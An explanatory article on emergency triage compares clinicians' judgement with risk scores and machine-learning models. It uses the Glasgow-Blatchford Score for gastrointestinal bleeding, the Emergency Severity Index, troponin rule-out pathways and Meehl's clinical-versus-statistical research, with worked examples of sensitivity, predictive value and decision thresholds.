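# Human and algorithmic judgement in clinical triage: ruling out emergencies and reasoning beyond the model

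## Triage decisions and the two ways of making them

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where the patient should receive it. Emergency departments triage because patients often arrive faster than staff can see them, and some have an emergent condition, one that can kill or disable unless treated within minutes or hours. Armies sorted their wounded long before hospitals did. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, credits Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s, with the rule that the most dangerously wounded come first, whatever their rank. In a modern hospital, a nurse usually makes the first decision, quickly and with limited information. Physicians make the later ones, and for some conditions they can use a formula.

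Acute bleeding from the digestive tract shows the difficulty. American hospitals admit nearly 80% of patients who come to an emergency department with bleeding from the upper part of the tract, according to the American College of Gastroenterology's *ACG Clinical Guideline* (Laine, Barkun and colleagues, 2021). About 2% die. Some of the admitted patients need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, while others would have done just as well at home, and staff have to tell them apart within hours.

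### From the front desk to the decision to admit

A hypothetical 46-year-old woman has had black, tarry stools since yesterday. Such stools, called melena, are one sign of bleeding in the oesophagus, stomach or duodenum, and vomiting blood is another.

The triage nurse asks the woman what has happened, looks at her colour and breathing, and takes her pulse (88) and blood pressure (124/78). The nurse judges that she does not need immediate lifesaving treatment and is unlikely to get worse soon. The nurse expects her to need blood tests and an intravenous drug, and gives her the middle level on a five-level scale. This level determines her place in the queue, but not whether she will be admitted to hospital.

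When the blood results come back, somebody works out her Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a points total built from blood tests, pulse, blood pressure and a few items of history. She scores 1, for the black stool. Laine and colleagues suggest sending patients home with outpatient follow-up at a score of 0 or 1. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, asks clinicians to consider early discharge at 0. Committees chose these thresholds, and her score is within the American one for going home but one point above the English one.

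The physician then decides whether to discharge her. Laine and colleagues want that decision to reflect the patient's age, other illnesses, reliability, social support and access to care after discharge. A University of New Mexico protocol sets out several such considerations as written conditions, including that the bleeding has stopped and that the patient has social support and can reach a medical facility. If the woman lives alone, an hour's drive from the nearest hospital, a physician might reasonably keep her overnight despite her score, which accounts for liver disease but not for the distance to a hospital.

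### Ruling out and ruling in

A rule-out decision is a decision that a dangerous condition is unlikely enough for the patient to wait, go home or skip further tests. A rule-in decision is a decision that the condition is likely enough for staff to act on it, for instance by admitting the patient or calling a specialist. A test can be good at one and poor at the other. The table shows how a rule flags or clears 100 invented patients, 20 of whom have a dangerous bleed.

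| | Dangerous bleed | No dangerous bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule flags the patient | 19 | 48 | 67 |
| Rule clears the patient | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the rule flags, here 19 of 20, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it clears, 32 of 80, or 40%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have the condition, 32 of 33, or 97%. For comparison, if a doctor chose patients to send home at random, on average 80% of them would have no dangerous bleed, because 80 of the 100 patients have none.

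The same rule is poor at ruling in. Of the 67 people it flags, only 19 have a dangerous bleed, so a flag means little more than that clinicians should keep looking. That can be acceptable, because a false alarm takes up a bed and causes some worry, while a miss may be fatal. Anyone who builds a rule for clearing patients will accept many false alarms to avoid one miss.

Sensitivity and negative predictive value are easy to confuse, because each missed patient lowers both. In the guideline, Laine and colleagues mix the two, setting their safety target in one place as a 1% false negative rate, which means 99% sensitivity, and in another as a 1% risk of transfusion, a procedure to stop the bleeding, or death among the patients who may go home. Their worked example shows the difference. Of 250 hypothetical patients, 100 will need hospital treatment or die. The score flags 99 of them, so its sensitivity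 is 99%. It also correctly clears 50 of the other 150, so 51 people go home, one of them wrongly, which is a risk of about 2%.

### Formula and judgement

Statistical prediction combines recorded facts using a fixed formula fitted to past cases. The formula may be a points score that a doctor can add up on paper or a machine-learning model with thousands of terms. In clinical judgement, a clinician informally combines everything he or she has noticed about a patient.

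The two methods differ in how they combine the evidence, regardless of who gathered it. For example, the black stool counted in the score is something a person saw and described. The same physician can use both methods on one patient within five minutes, first adding up the points and then considering the long drive home.

Whoever builds a model has to settle four things in advance, and together they make up its specification.

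The model's inputs are the facts it uses. The bleeding score has eight inputs. Anything else that bears on how the patient will fare is outside information, even if it is obvious to someone at the bedside.

In most of the studies behind the American guideline, the outcome that the model predicted was a composite of transfusion, treatment to stop the bleeding, and death. A patient with a slow bleed from a tumour needs a diagnosis within weeks but no transfusion that night, so such a study would count them as having needed nothing.

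The population, meaning the group of patients used to fit the model, matters because a formula that works in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients. Laine and colleagues discuss a machine-learning model by Shung and colleagues that matched the points score on sensitivity and cleared more of the patients who needed no treatment, but they left it out of their recommendation because it had been evaluated in only one setting.

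The last consideration is which errors the model's builders or users most want to avoid. Users can set the Shung model to a sensitivity of 99% or 100%, and the 100% setting classes fewer people as safe to send home. The guideline panel considered 99% reasonable. That judgement depends on how many needless admissions one would accept to prevent a single miss, which no blood test can determine.

### The Emergency Severity Index

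The five-level scale on the nurse's screen is, in the United States, almost always the Emergency Severity Index. Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised it in 1998, and the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its use at 94% of American emergency departments. Level 1 is the most urgent. The nurse works through four questions in order:

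1. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now? If so, level 1.
2. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
3. How many kinds of resource will the patient need before someone can decide where they go next? None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3. Several different blood tests count as one kind; a blood test and an X-ray count as two.
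4. Are the vital signs worrying? For an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider the level.

This is an algorithm in the sense of a flow chart, not a statistical prediction. Only the fourth question has fixed numbers for vital signs, and the nurse uses them only as a prompt to reconsider. The Emergency Nurses Association describes the resulting level as a "summative clinical judgment", and cites research that found nurses were about 43% accurate on the second question. ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* reports that 50 to 70% of patients are placed in level 3, the middle level, and that these patients have an uncertain course and long waits.

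The largest check of the index's accuracy, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), examined 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 at the northern California branch of Kaiser Permanente, a health system that runs 21 emergency departments there. The correct level for each visit had not been recorded, so a team of emergency physicians and nurses wrote definitions for inferring it from the care that followed. A level 3 visit counted as undertriage, meaning the nurse had assigned too low an urgency, if the patient went on to need a critical drug or help with breathing. It counted as overtriage if the patient used fewer than two kinds of resource. Clinicians who checked 200 random records without seeing the computer's classifications agreed with them 96% of the time.

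By this measure, nurses assigned the wrong level at 32.2% of visits. They overestimated urgency at 28.9% of visits and underestimated it at 3.3%, or 176,131 visits. Sax and colleagues class about a third of that undertriage as clinically meaningful. Among patients who turned out to need critical treatment, 65.9% had received level 1 or 2. The rest had received less urgent levels, including people with strokes that called for clot-dissolving drugs (level 4) and people in septic shock (level 3).

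The errors were more common in some groups than in others. After adjustment for vital signs, other illnesses and many other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than white patients, and Black men had a 41.0% higher risk than white women. Before adjustment, 4.0% of Black patients' visits and 3.1% of white patients' visits were undertriaged. Overtriage was also 4.6% more common among Black patients. Younger people, men and people from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get a wrong level in either direction. The finding on age seems to conflict with the Emergency Nurses Association's warning that people over 65 are at greater risk of undertriage. In the Kaiser data, patients aged 80 and above had about a third lower risk of undertriage than those under 30.

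Some of the widest gaps involved facts that were already in the medical record. Undertriage was 36.7% more likely for patients who had recently been in intensive care and 30.3% more likely for those on insulin or a sulfonylurea, diabetes drugs that can cause dangerously low blood sugar. An injection of concentrated glucose was one of the most common reasons a visit counted as undertriage.

All these figures grade triage decisions by the care patients later received. The Emergency Nurses Association lists a health worker's needle-stick injury among its examples for level 2, because treatment to prevent infection is urgent. If the worker then needs only a blood test and some tablets, the definitions count the visit as overtriage, because tablets are not a resource and the blood test is only one. The triage level can also affect later care, if physicians order more tests for patients labelled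 more urgent. EMRA, an American association for emergency physicians in training, warns its members about this effect and calls it triage cueing bias. The racial gap is large enough to take seriously, but the audit cannot identify its cause, because the method will also register a difference in triage if two groups get different treatment for the same illness after nurses have triaged them the same way.

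In a follow-up, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients from the same departments who had a heart attack, a bleed around the brain or a tear in the aorta. When two of the researchers reread a sample of the charts, they agreed with the label "overtriaged" less than half the time. Many of the patients given that label had rightly received level 1 but had left the department for definitive care before anyone there treated them. This problem is peculiar to very sick patients, so it does not overturn the 28.9%, though it does lower confidence in that figure.

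The same study found that undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited about 9 minutes longer for a scan order and 18 minutes longer for an order for the drug that slows the heart. For heart attacks, the triage level made less than a minute's difference. The researchers attribute this to a standing protocol in all 21 departments, under which triage nurses get a rapid electrocardiogram. This fixed rule made the nurse's estimate of urgency matter much less for those patients.

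### The proposed division of labour

One simple way to divide triage, perhaps too simple, is to have algorithms do the fast ruling out, because a formula applies the same threshold to every patient at any hour. Clinicians would then handle what the model leaves out, since they can notice things the formula doesn't include. One example is the broken-leg case, named after an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a rare fact missing from the formula plainly overturns its prediction.

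This is a hypothesis, and parts of it already look doubtful. The Kaiser audit cannot directly support the first half, because the index is mostly structured judgement and the study did not compare nurses with a formula. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI-assisted and remote triage and found that the models rank adult patients by risk well, but they did not find that this establishes an advantage at the thresholds where staff have to act, or better results for patients. The insulin and the intensive-care stays are a problem for the second half, because in those examples people overlooked a relevant fact that a computer with access to the record could have caught.

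Evidence can also contradict the proposal's predictions. If clinicians clear as many patients with as few misses without a score as with one, the formula contributes less to ruling out emergencies than the proposal assumes. If overrides, in which clinicians act against a model's recommendation, do more harm than good on average, then clinicians must be able to judge when outside information matters as well as notice it. What the model leaves out may also change, since a language model can take the nurse's free-text note as input, and that note might well include the long drive home.

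## How a risk score rules out an emergency

To build a score that rules out an emergency, developers first choose an outcome that clinicians must not miss. They then fit points to past cases, set a cut-off that catches nearly everyone with that outcome, and test the score on new patients. Clinicians should use the score only after that test. The cut-off matters most for safety, and setting it requires developers to weigh the harm of missing an emergency against the harm of investigating patients who don't have one.

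### The outcome and the points

The Glasgow-Blatchford Score estimates the risk that someone with upper gastrointestinal bleeding will need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or will die within 30 days. Its creators fitted it in 2000 to data from 1,748 British patients (Mohammadyari, Aflak and colleagues, 2025, *Risk stratification and scoring systems in upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding*). To fit a score, its builders work out from past records how much each finding raises the chance of the outcome. For a points score, they then turn those weights into small whole numbers.

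| Finding | Possible points |
|---|---|
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0, 2, 3, 4 or 6 |
| Haemoglobin, men | 0, 1, 3 or 6 |
| Haemoglobin, women | 0, 1 or 6 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0, 1, 2 or 3 |
| Fast pulse | 0 or 1 |
| Black stool | 0 or 1 |
| Fainting | 0 or 2 |
| Liver disease | 0 or 2 |
| Heart failure | 0 or 2 |

Eight findings can add points to the score. The patient's sex is a ninth input because it determines which haemoglobin scale applies. The total ranges from 0 to 23, so the American guideline's limit of 1 for sending patients home is near the bottom of the scale.

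A score that predicts one outcome well may predict another badly. Stanley, Laine and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of risk scoring systems for patients presenting with upper gastrointestinal bleeding*, tested five scores on 3,012 patients at six hospitals in Europe, North America, Asia and Oceania. They measured how often each score ranked a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For intervention or death, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score reached 0.86 and AIMS65 reached 0.68. For death alone, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score reached 0.64 and AIMS65 reached 0.77. Much of the difference probably comes from age, which is one of the five items in AIMS65 but is not part of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score.

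The score predicts intervention partly because haemoglobin affects both. The hospitals in that study generally gave blood when haemoglobin fell to 70 to 80 grams per litre, so a low haemoglobin can add as many as six points to a patient's score and also prompt the transfusion that counts as the outcome. This cannot be the whole explanation. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, left transfusion out of their outcome, and the score still caught about 98% of patients who had the outcome at the usual cut-off.

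### Setting the cut-off from costs

Someone has to decide how high a patient's risk can be before they should not be sent home. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) introduced the standard way to reason about this. The paper is about treatment, but its argument also applies to admission.

Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of a bleed that needs hospital care. Let *B* be the benefit of needed care, meaning how much better off a patient with such a bleed is in hospital than at home. Let *H* be the harm of needless care, meaning how much worse off a patient without such a bleed is after a hospital stay, counting the lost days, the cost and the risk of infection. Admitting the patient has an expected benefit of *p* × *B* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*. The two are equal when

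*p* × *B* = (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to *p* = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

Above that probability, admission does more good than harm on average. The threshold is 1% if the benefit is 99 times the harm, 5% if it is 19 times the harm, and 50% if the two are equal.

No hospital measures *B* and *H* on a common scale, so the formula is often more useful in reverse, to find the trade-off that a given threshold implies. A panel that wants to admit everyone with a risk above 1% is accepting up to 99 needless admissions to avoid sending home one patient who needed care. Clinicians who find that ratio excessive should want a higher threshold.

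The threshold applies to each patient's own risk, which can be well above the average for the group that a rule clears. If a rule clears patients with a score of 0, who have a 1% risk, and equally many with a score of 1, who have a 5% risk, the average risk in the cleared group is 3%. A hospital with a 4% threshold might approve that rule based on the average, although half the patients it sends home would be above the threshold.

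Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) point out in *The threshold model revisited* that the formula also assumes the benefit of treatment does not depend on the probability of disease. This assumption fails when doctors define the disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot, because the event then counts twice, in the probability and in the benefit. For those cases, Djulbegovic and colleagues derive a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events that treatment prevents. For example, if a drug seriously harms 0.5% of patients and prevents half of the events, doctors should give it when the risk of an event exceeds 1%. This threshold assumes that an event and a serious harm from the drug are equally bad, and the researchers add a weight for patients who see them differently.

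A bleeding score is a borderline case because its "condition" is defined by what happened to the patient after triage. The original formula still works if the condition means a bleed already severe enough at triage to need treatment. It works less well if the condition includes deaths that a hospital stay might have prevented.

### Why the negative result is the useful one

At a cut-off of 1, the bleeding score has a sensitivity of about 98% and a specificity of about 33%. The table shows the results of a rule with the same sensitivity and specificity in 10,000 hypothetical patients, first at a prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) of 5% and then at 42%.

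| | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 42% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 4,200 |
| With the condition, but cleared | 10 | 84 |
| Without the condition, and cleared | 3,135 | 1,914 |
| Risk among cleared patients | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Risk among flagged patients | 7.1% | 51% |

At the lower prevalence, only a negative result is strong enough to act on. It lowers a patient's risk from 5% to 0.3%, while a positive result raises it only to about 7%.

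A negative result changes the odds of the condition much more than a positive one because of the test's two error rates. An affected patient has a 2% chance of a negative result and an unaffected patient has a 33% chance, so a negative result divides the odds by about 16. The chances of a positive result are 98% and 67%, so a positive result multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. These factors are the same at both prevalences, but the starting odds differ. The risk among cleared patients is therefore 0.3% in one hospital and about 4% in the other, which is more than a hospital with a 1% threshold would accept.

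A high negative predictive value can therefore be weak evidence that a rule works. The review *The Evolution of Accelerated Diagnostic Protocols for Suspected Myocardial Infarction* (Hatherley, Collinson and colleagues, 2026) includes a study of 6,633 patients tested for a heart attack, of whom only 16 had one or died of cardiovascular disease within 30 days. The rule's negative predictive value was 100%, but sending everyone home without a test would have achieved 99.8%.

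In *Clinical Performance of Prediction Rules and Nasogastric Lavage*, Dakik, Srygley and colleagues (2017) tested the Glasgow-Blatchford Score for bleeding in the gut on 393 patients at a large American academic centre. The score had a sensitivity of 98.3% but a negative predictive value of only 90%, so one in ten of the patients it cleared had a significant bleed. The definition of a significant bleed was broad, however, and included worrying signs at endoscopy (a camera examination of the gut) as well as transfusion, surgery and death.

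### Testing the cut-off on new patients

Validation means testing the finished score on patients whose data were not used to build it. Stanley and colleagues did this for the bleeding score and looked for a cut-off that would catch at least 95% of the patients who needed intervention or died. They chose a score of 0 or 1 as the threshold for sending patients home, which gave a sensitivity of 98.6% and a specificity of 34.6%. About 19 of the 564 patients with those scores (3.4%) needed an intervention or died. Most of the interventions were transfusions. About eight patients needed treatment through an endoscope and about two died.

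Other risk scores did worse, even at their lowest possible totals. Of patients who scored 0 on the admission Rockall score, 14% had an intervention or died, as did 25% of those who scored 0 on AIMS65.

The American College of Physicians (2017) described the choice of cut-off as a compromise. A cut-off of 0 identifies few patients as low risk and may barely change admission rates, while a cut-off of 2 may lead clinicians to send home too many people who need treatment. A cut-off of 1 classified almost one in five patients as low risk.

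Admission policies at three of the study sites may have made that result look better than it was. Glasgow and Odense already avoided admitting patients with a score of 0 or 1 unless there was another reason to, and Truro did the same for patients under 70 with a score of up to 2. Patients at home are less likely than patients on a ward to get a borderline transfusion, so these policies could have lowered the number of interventions among low scorers. The policies are unlikely to have hidden many serious bleeds, because the researchers followed 95% of patients for 30 days.

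### Physicians and the score on the same 3,617 patients

Alur and colleagues compared cut-offs with physicians' decisions. Their data covered 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. They counted an adverse outcome if a patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home from the emergency department and was back in hospital within 30 days. A purely diagnostic endoscopy did not count. By this definition, about 42% of patients had an adverse outcome, and physicians admitted 86%.

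The cohort included patients with bleeding from the lower digestive tract, for which the score was not designed. Alur and colleagues use the same score for all patients, citing an earlier validation for those with lower-tract bleeding.

The table converts the reported sensitivity and specificity into numbers of patients, taking 42% of 3,617 (1,519) as affected and the other 2,098 as unaffected. Both measures are rounded to two decimal places, so the brackets show the range of missed patients that the rounding of sensitivity allows.

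| Decision rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Affected patients sent home | Needless admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 0.99 | 0.24 | 15 (8–23) | about 1,590 |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 15 (8–23) | about 1,700 |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 30 (23–38) | about 1,410 |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 46 (38–53) | about 1,200 |
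| Admit if score is above 7 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 410 (403–418) | about 340 |

The last rule is the most accurate, making the correct decision for 79% of patients, compared with 55% for the physicians. But it would send home about 410 people who went on to have an adverse outcome.

Accuracy gives this result because it treats a missed patient and a needless admission as equally bad, which means setting *B* equal to *H* and the treatment threshold at 50%. Raising the cut-off from 1 to 7 avoids about 1,070 needless admissions but misses about 380 more patients, a little under three avoided admissions for each extra miss. Few physicians would accept that exchange for bleeding patients, and a 1% threshold would require at least 99 avoided admissions for each extra miss.

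At the usual cut-off of 1, the score leads to about 190 fewer needless admissions than the physicians' judgement. The central estimate is that it also misses 15 more patients, though rounding allows anything from no difference to 30 more. A hospital using the score would avoid roughly 13 needless admissions for each extra miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the misses are, and some will be patients who came back within the month and recovered. At the strictest cut-off, 0, the score misses about as many patients as the physicians did and leads to about 110 more needless admissions.

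The table also allows a rough estimate of the risk at a single score. About 8% of the cohort, or roughly 290 patients, scored exactly 1, and on the central estimates about 15 of them (5%) had an adverse outcome. Because of rounding, the rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to over 10%. Still, the risk for patients with a score of 1 may well be above a 1% threshold, even if the guideline clears them.

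The comparison slightly favours the score because only patients whom a physician sent home could count as affected through readmission. If the score would have discharged someone whom the physician admitted, nobody can know whether that person would have come back. Researchers call outcomes selective labels when an earlier human decision makes them observable for only some patients. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is much smaller here than it could be, because a gastrointestinal specialist rather than the admitting emergency physician usually decides on urgent treatment.

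These totals show that physicians at these hospitals were already ruling out dangerous bleeding very safely by admitting nearly everyone. We can't tell from the totals whether the physicians also knew things the score leaves out.

### A model built into the health record

If sensitivity has to stay near 99%, a risk score can only improve by recognising more of the patients who need no intervention. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based Machine Learning Model* (Shung, Chan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that attempts this using structured fields from the electronic record, such as test results, that are available within four hours of arrival. The model predicts the same outcome as the Glasgow-Blatchford Score. It is a later model than the one the American guideline panel discussed.

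The model was trained on 2,546 patients from two hospitals and validated on 850 more from the same hospitals, then on 926 from a third. With each tool set to 99% sensitivity, the model identified 37.9% of patients as very low risk, compared with 18.5% for the Glasgow-Blatchford Score and 11.7% for the Oakland Score, another points score.

These percentages are probably shares of the unaffected patients, because Shung and colleagues report specificity at 99% sensitivity. The score's 18.5% also matches the 19% specificity that Alur and colleagues found for a cut-off of 0, whereas only about 12% of all their patients scored 0. If so, the model clears about twice as many of the people who could safely go home as the score does.

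Clearing more unaffected patients also makes each clearance safer. Suppose 420 of 1,000 patients are affected and both tools miss 1% of them, or about four people. The points score clears about 107 unaffected patients along with those four, so nearly 4% of the patients it clears are affected. The model clears about 220 unaffected patients and misses the same number of affected ones, which lowers the risk to about 2%.

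The model also saves staff some work. Mohammadyari and colleagues list the time needed to calculate the points score as one reason doctors in busy departments do not use it. *Yale New Haven Health creates Epic application*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a version of the Yale group's model that runs inside Epic, a widely used record system, and collects the data automatically.

The doubling still needs confirmation. The third hospital used the same record system as the first two, so a hospital with different software and coding habits would be a harder test. The comparison also used past records and did not measure whether physicians who saw the model's output would discharge more patients. In *Machine learning in the assessment and management of acute gastrointestinal bleeding*, Nigam, Murphy and colleagues call for clinical trials before hospitals rely on such models, and say the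 models should support clinicians' decisions, not replace them.

### Chest pain: a rule with a better test behind it

Emergency departments use the same method for suspected heart attacks, with much better results. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein, troponin, into the blood, and high-sensitivity tests can measure very small amounts of it. The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)*, an international consensus document, describes several pathways that use these tests for patients whose electrocardiogram does not show the most obvious kind of heart attack.

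The European Society of Cardiology's pathway uses two blood samples taken an hour apart. Patients with a very low first value, or a low value that hardly changes, go into the rule-out group, while those with a high value or a marked rise go into the rule-in group. Everyone else stays for observation, usually with another sample at three hours. Pauker and Kassirer proposed a similar scheme in their original paper, with one threshold below which doctors should withhold treatment, another above which they should treat at once, and further testing in between.

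Hatherley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the one-hour pathway had a pooled sensitivity of 99.1% for ruling out a heart attack. The older version, with samples taken three hours apart, reached 93.7%. Even the one-hour version was weaker at ruling in heart attacks, since only 65.1% of the patients in its rule-in group were having one.

In one of the largest cohorts in the review, 17% of 4,368 patients had a heart attack. The pathway cleared 2,493 patients (57%) and missed about five heart attacks among them, a risk of 0.2%. The bleeding score clears about 20% of patients at a risk of 3 or 4%. Part of the difference is that fewer of the chest-pain patients had the condition being ruled out. The test is also more specific, clearing about 68% of the patients without a heart attack, about twice the bleeding score's share. This is probably because troponin comes directly from the injured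 organ, while a pulse or a urea level can be abnormal for many reasons.

A higher cut-off clears more patients but misses more heart attacks. In a study of one manufacturer's troponin test in 1,631 patients, 170 of whom had a heart attack, a single value below 2 nanograms per litre cleared 27% of patients with a sensitivity of 98.8%. Raising the cut-off to 5 cleared 50%, but sensitivity fell to 94.7%. The higher cut-off therefore cleared roughly 375 more people and missed seven more heart attacks, a risk of about 2% among the additional patients. According to *Revisiting High-Sensitivity Cardiac Troponin Abnormal Baseline Cutoffs*, 5 nanograms per litre is also the baseline that the American drug regulator, the FDA, defines for rapid rule-out with this type of troponin. Manufacturers' tests differ, so hospitals need a cut-off validated for the test they use.

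A pathway can perform worse in a new place. High-STEACS, a Scottish pathway, had sensitivities of about 98 to 99% in cohorts from its developers' programme, but 90.3% in an American cohort.

There is less evidence from actual use than from stored blood results. Hatherley and colleagues found only one randomised trial of the one-hour pathway, in which the rule-out group's sensitivity was 96.6%, based on 59 events. Only ten patients had a further heart attack of the usual kind after going home, one of whom clinicians had discharged using the pathway. *Cardiac troponin at the point of care* reports randomised trials in which the simpler approach of clearing patients on a single sample reduced repeat testing and hospital admissions. It also reports that this approach identifies between 20 and 50% of emergency patients as low risk.

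### What a person has to check first

A score applies only to the kind of patient it was built for, so someone has to check that the patient fits. University of New Mexico Health Sciences' *Emergency Department Adult Upper GI Bleed Triage Guideline* restricts the bleeding score to adults and excludes anyone who started bleeding after admission or who needs a hospital bed for another reason. At a score of 2, staff must speak to a gastrointestinal specialist before they consider discharge. At 3 or more, they should strongly consider admission.

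Even an item that looks like a plain fact can require judgement. The protocol's definition of liver disease includes suspected cirrhosis and any other reason to suspect raised pressure in the abdominal veins, which can cause heavy bleeding. If a clinician doesn't consider liver disease in a patient who meets this definition, the total will be two points too low, enough to turn a score of 3 into a score of 1.

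Software that calculates a score automatically also has to find the right patients, or it will reassure people about a condition they never had. Nigam and colleagues describe a study in which a program processed clinicians' written notes to find patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Of the patients it labelled as having the condition, 85% did have it, compared with 69% of those labelled using a standard system of medical codes.

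Mohammadyari and colleagues report that clinicians are often uneasy about sending older patients home even at a score of 0, and see a need for a version of the score that takes age into account. Truro's policy of limiting early discharge to patients under 70 was one way to deal with this.

### Hospitals with few low-risk patients

A safe cut-off is of little use if hardly anyone falls below it. Stanley and colleagues found that the share of patients with a score of 0 or 1 ranged from 9% in Dunedin to 31% in Glasgow. In *The Predictive Value of Glasgow-Blatchford Score*, Correia, Spínola and colleagues (2023) found a share of only 4.3% among 149 patients at a Portuguese emergency department, where the average score was 10.3. *Does Preendoscopy Rockall Score Safely Identify Low Risk Patients* reports that, at one hospital, a cut-off of 0 identified every affected patient but classed just 3.6%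 of all patients as low risk, with a specificity of 6.9%. Some observers have concluded that saving so few bed days does not justify the risk of outpatient care.

The strictest cut-off may also add little where physicians already recognise the safest patients. *Glasgow Blatchford Score of limited benefit for low-risk urban patients (2017)* reports that five years of records from three American hospitals, covering nearly 700,000 emergency visits, included 66 patients with upper gastrointestinal bleeding and a score of 0. Physicians sent 56 of them home, apparently mostly without using a score, since only 7 of the 36 physicians who answered a survey said they had recently used one for bleeding. The hospitals admitted the other ten, all of whom had arrived between 5 p.m. and 7 a.m. None of the ten needed a transfusion or treatment to stop bleeding. Sending home every patient who scored 0 would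 therefore have avoided about two admissions a year across the three hospitals.

That finding applies only to a cut-off of 0. A black stool alone adds a point, so the study excluded everyone who had one, including people like the 46-year-old woman with a score of 1. The researchers also did not look for higher-risk patients whom physicians had wrongly sent home. They suggest that a higher cut-off might be more useful, though somewhat less safe.

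### How many patients a safety claim needs

A rule that misses no patients in a study may still miss some in the long run. If a rule misses 1% of affected patients in the long run, the chance that it catches all 300 affected patients in a study is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A study with 300 affected patients and no misses can therefore rule out only miss rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. The usual shortcut for estimating this upper limit when there are no misses is to divide 3 by the number of affected patients.

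Only affected patients count towards this calculation, so at a prevalence of 5%, a study needs 6,000 patients to include 300 who count. Hatherley and colleagues describe the first evaluation of using a single troponin sample to rule out heart attacks. Among 703 patients, the rule missed none of the 130 heart attacks, but the published range for its sensitivity was 97.2 to 100%, so it might still miss almost 3 in 100. None of the ten low-risk patients whom the American hospitals kept in had an intervention, but the true rate could still be about one in four.

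The international study of the bleeding score is large by these standards, with 1,348 affected patients. The score missed about 19 of them, or 1.4%, but the true miss rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 0.9% to 2.2%. A year of cases from six hospitals was therefore not enough to establish whether sending home patients with a score of 1 meets a 99% sensitivity target, which allows a miss rate of at most 1%.

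## When formulas predict better than clinicians, and when they do not

In the bleeding cohort, physicians missed about as many affected patients as the strictest cut-off on the Glasgow-Blatchford Score did, and they admitted fewer people needlessly. That is surprising given the older research on prediction. Researchers have compared formulas with professional judgement in prisons, psychiatric hospitals and colleges since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually done as well or better.

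### Meehl's question

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons of clinicians and formulas. He restricted his question in three ways, as Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

The prediction must have a small set of possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole or whether a bleeding patient will need a transfusion. Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, such as what is wrong with a patient.

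The clinician and the formula must also work from the same data. The data can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient's mood, as long as someone records it as a number or a category.

Finally, Meehl scored both sides by their average accuracy over many cases, so a brilliant diagnosis counts for no more than a lucky guess.

Under these conditions, Meehl asked whether statistical rules or clinicians predict the future more accurately, and concluded that the rules would never do worse. He thought automating some of clinicians' predictions would improve care and simplify their work, but he did not want to abolish clinicians.

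### A century of comparisons

One of the earliest tests concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every prisoner.

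In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used an aptitude test and school marks. The counsellors had the same information, plus personality tests, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia had the most lopsided result of the three. The scale added up 30 ratings of each patient, some very impressionistic. Across 343 patients and five possible outcomes, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatric staff about 45%. The psychiatrists routinely made the same kind of observations themselves, so the scale's advantage probably came from how it combined the ratings.

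In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such studies from medicine, mental health, education, criminal justice and business. The formula was clearly better in 46% of the studies, the two methods were about level in 48%, and the clinician was clearly better in just under 6%. A clear difference meant a gap about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct, or between 90% and 95%.

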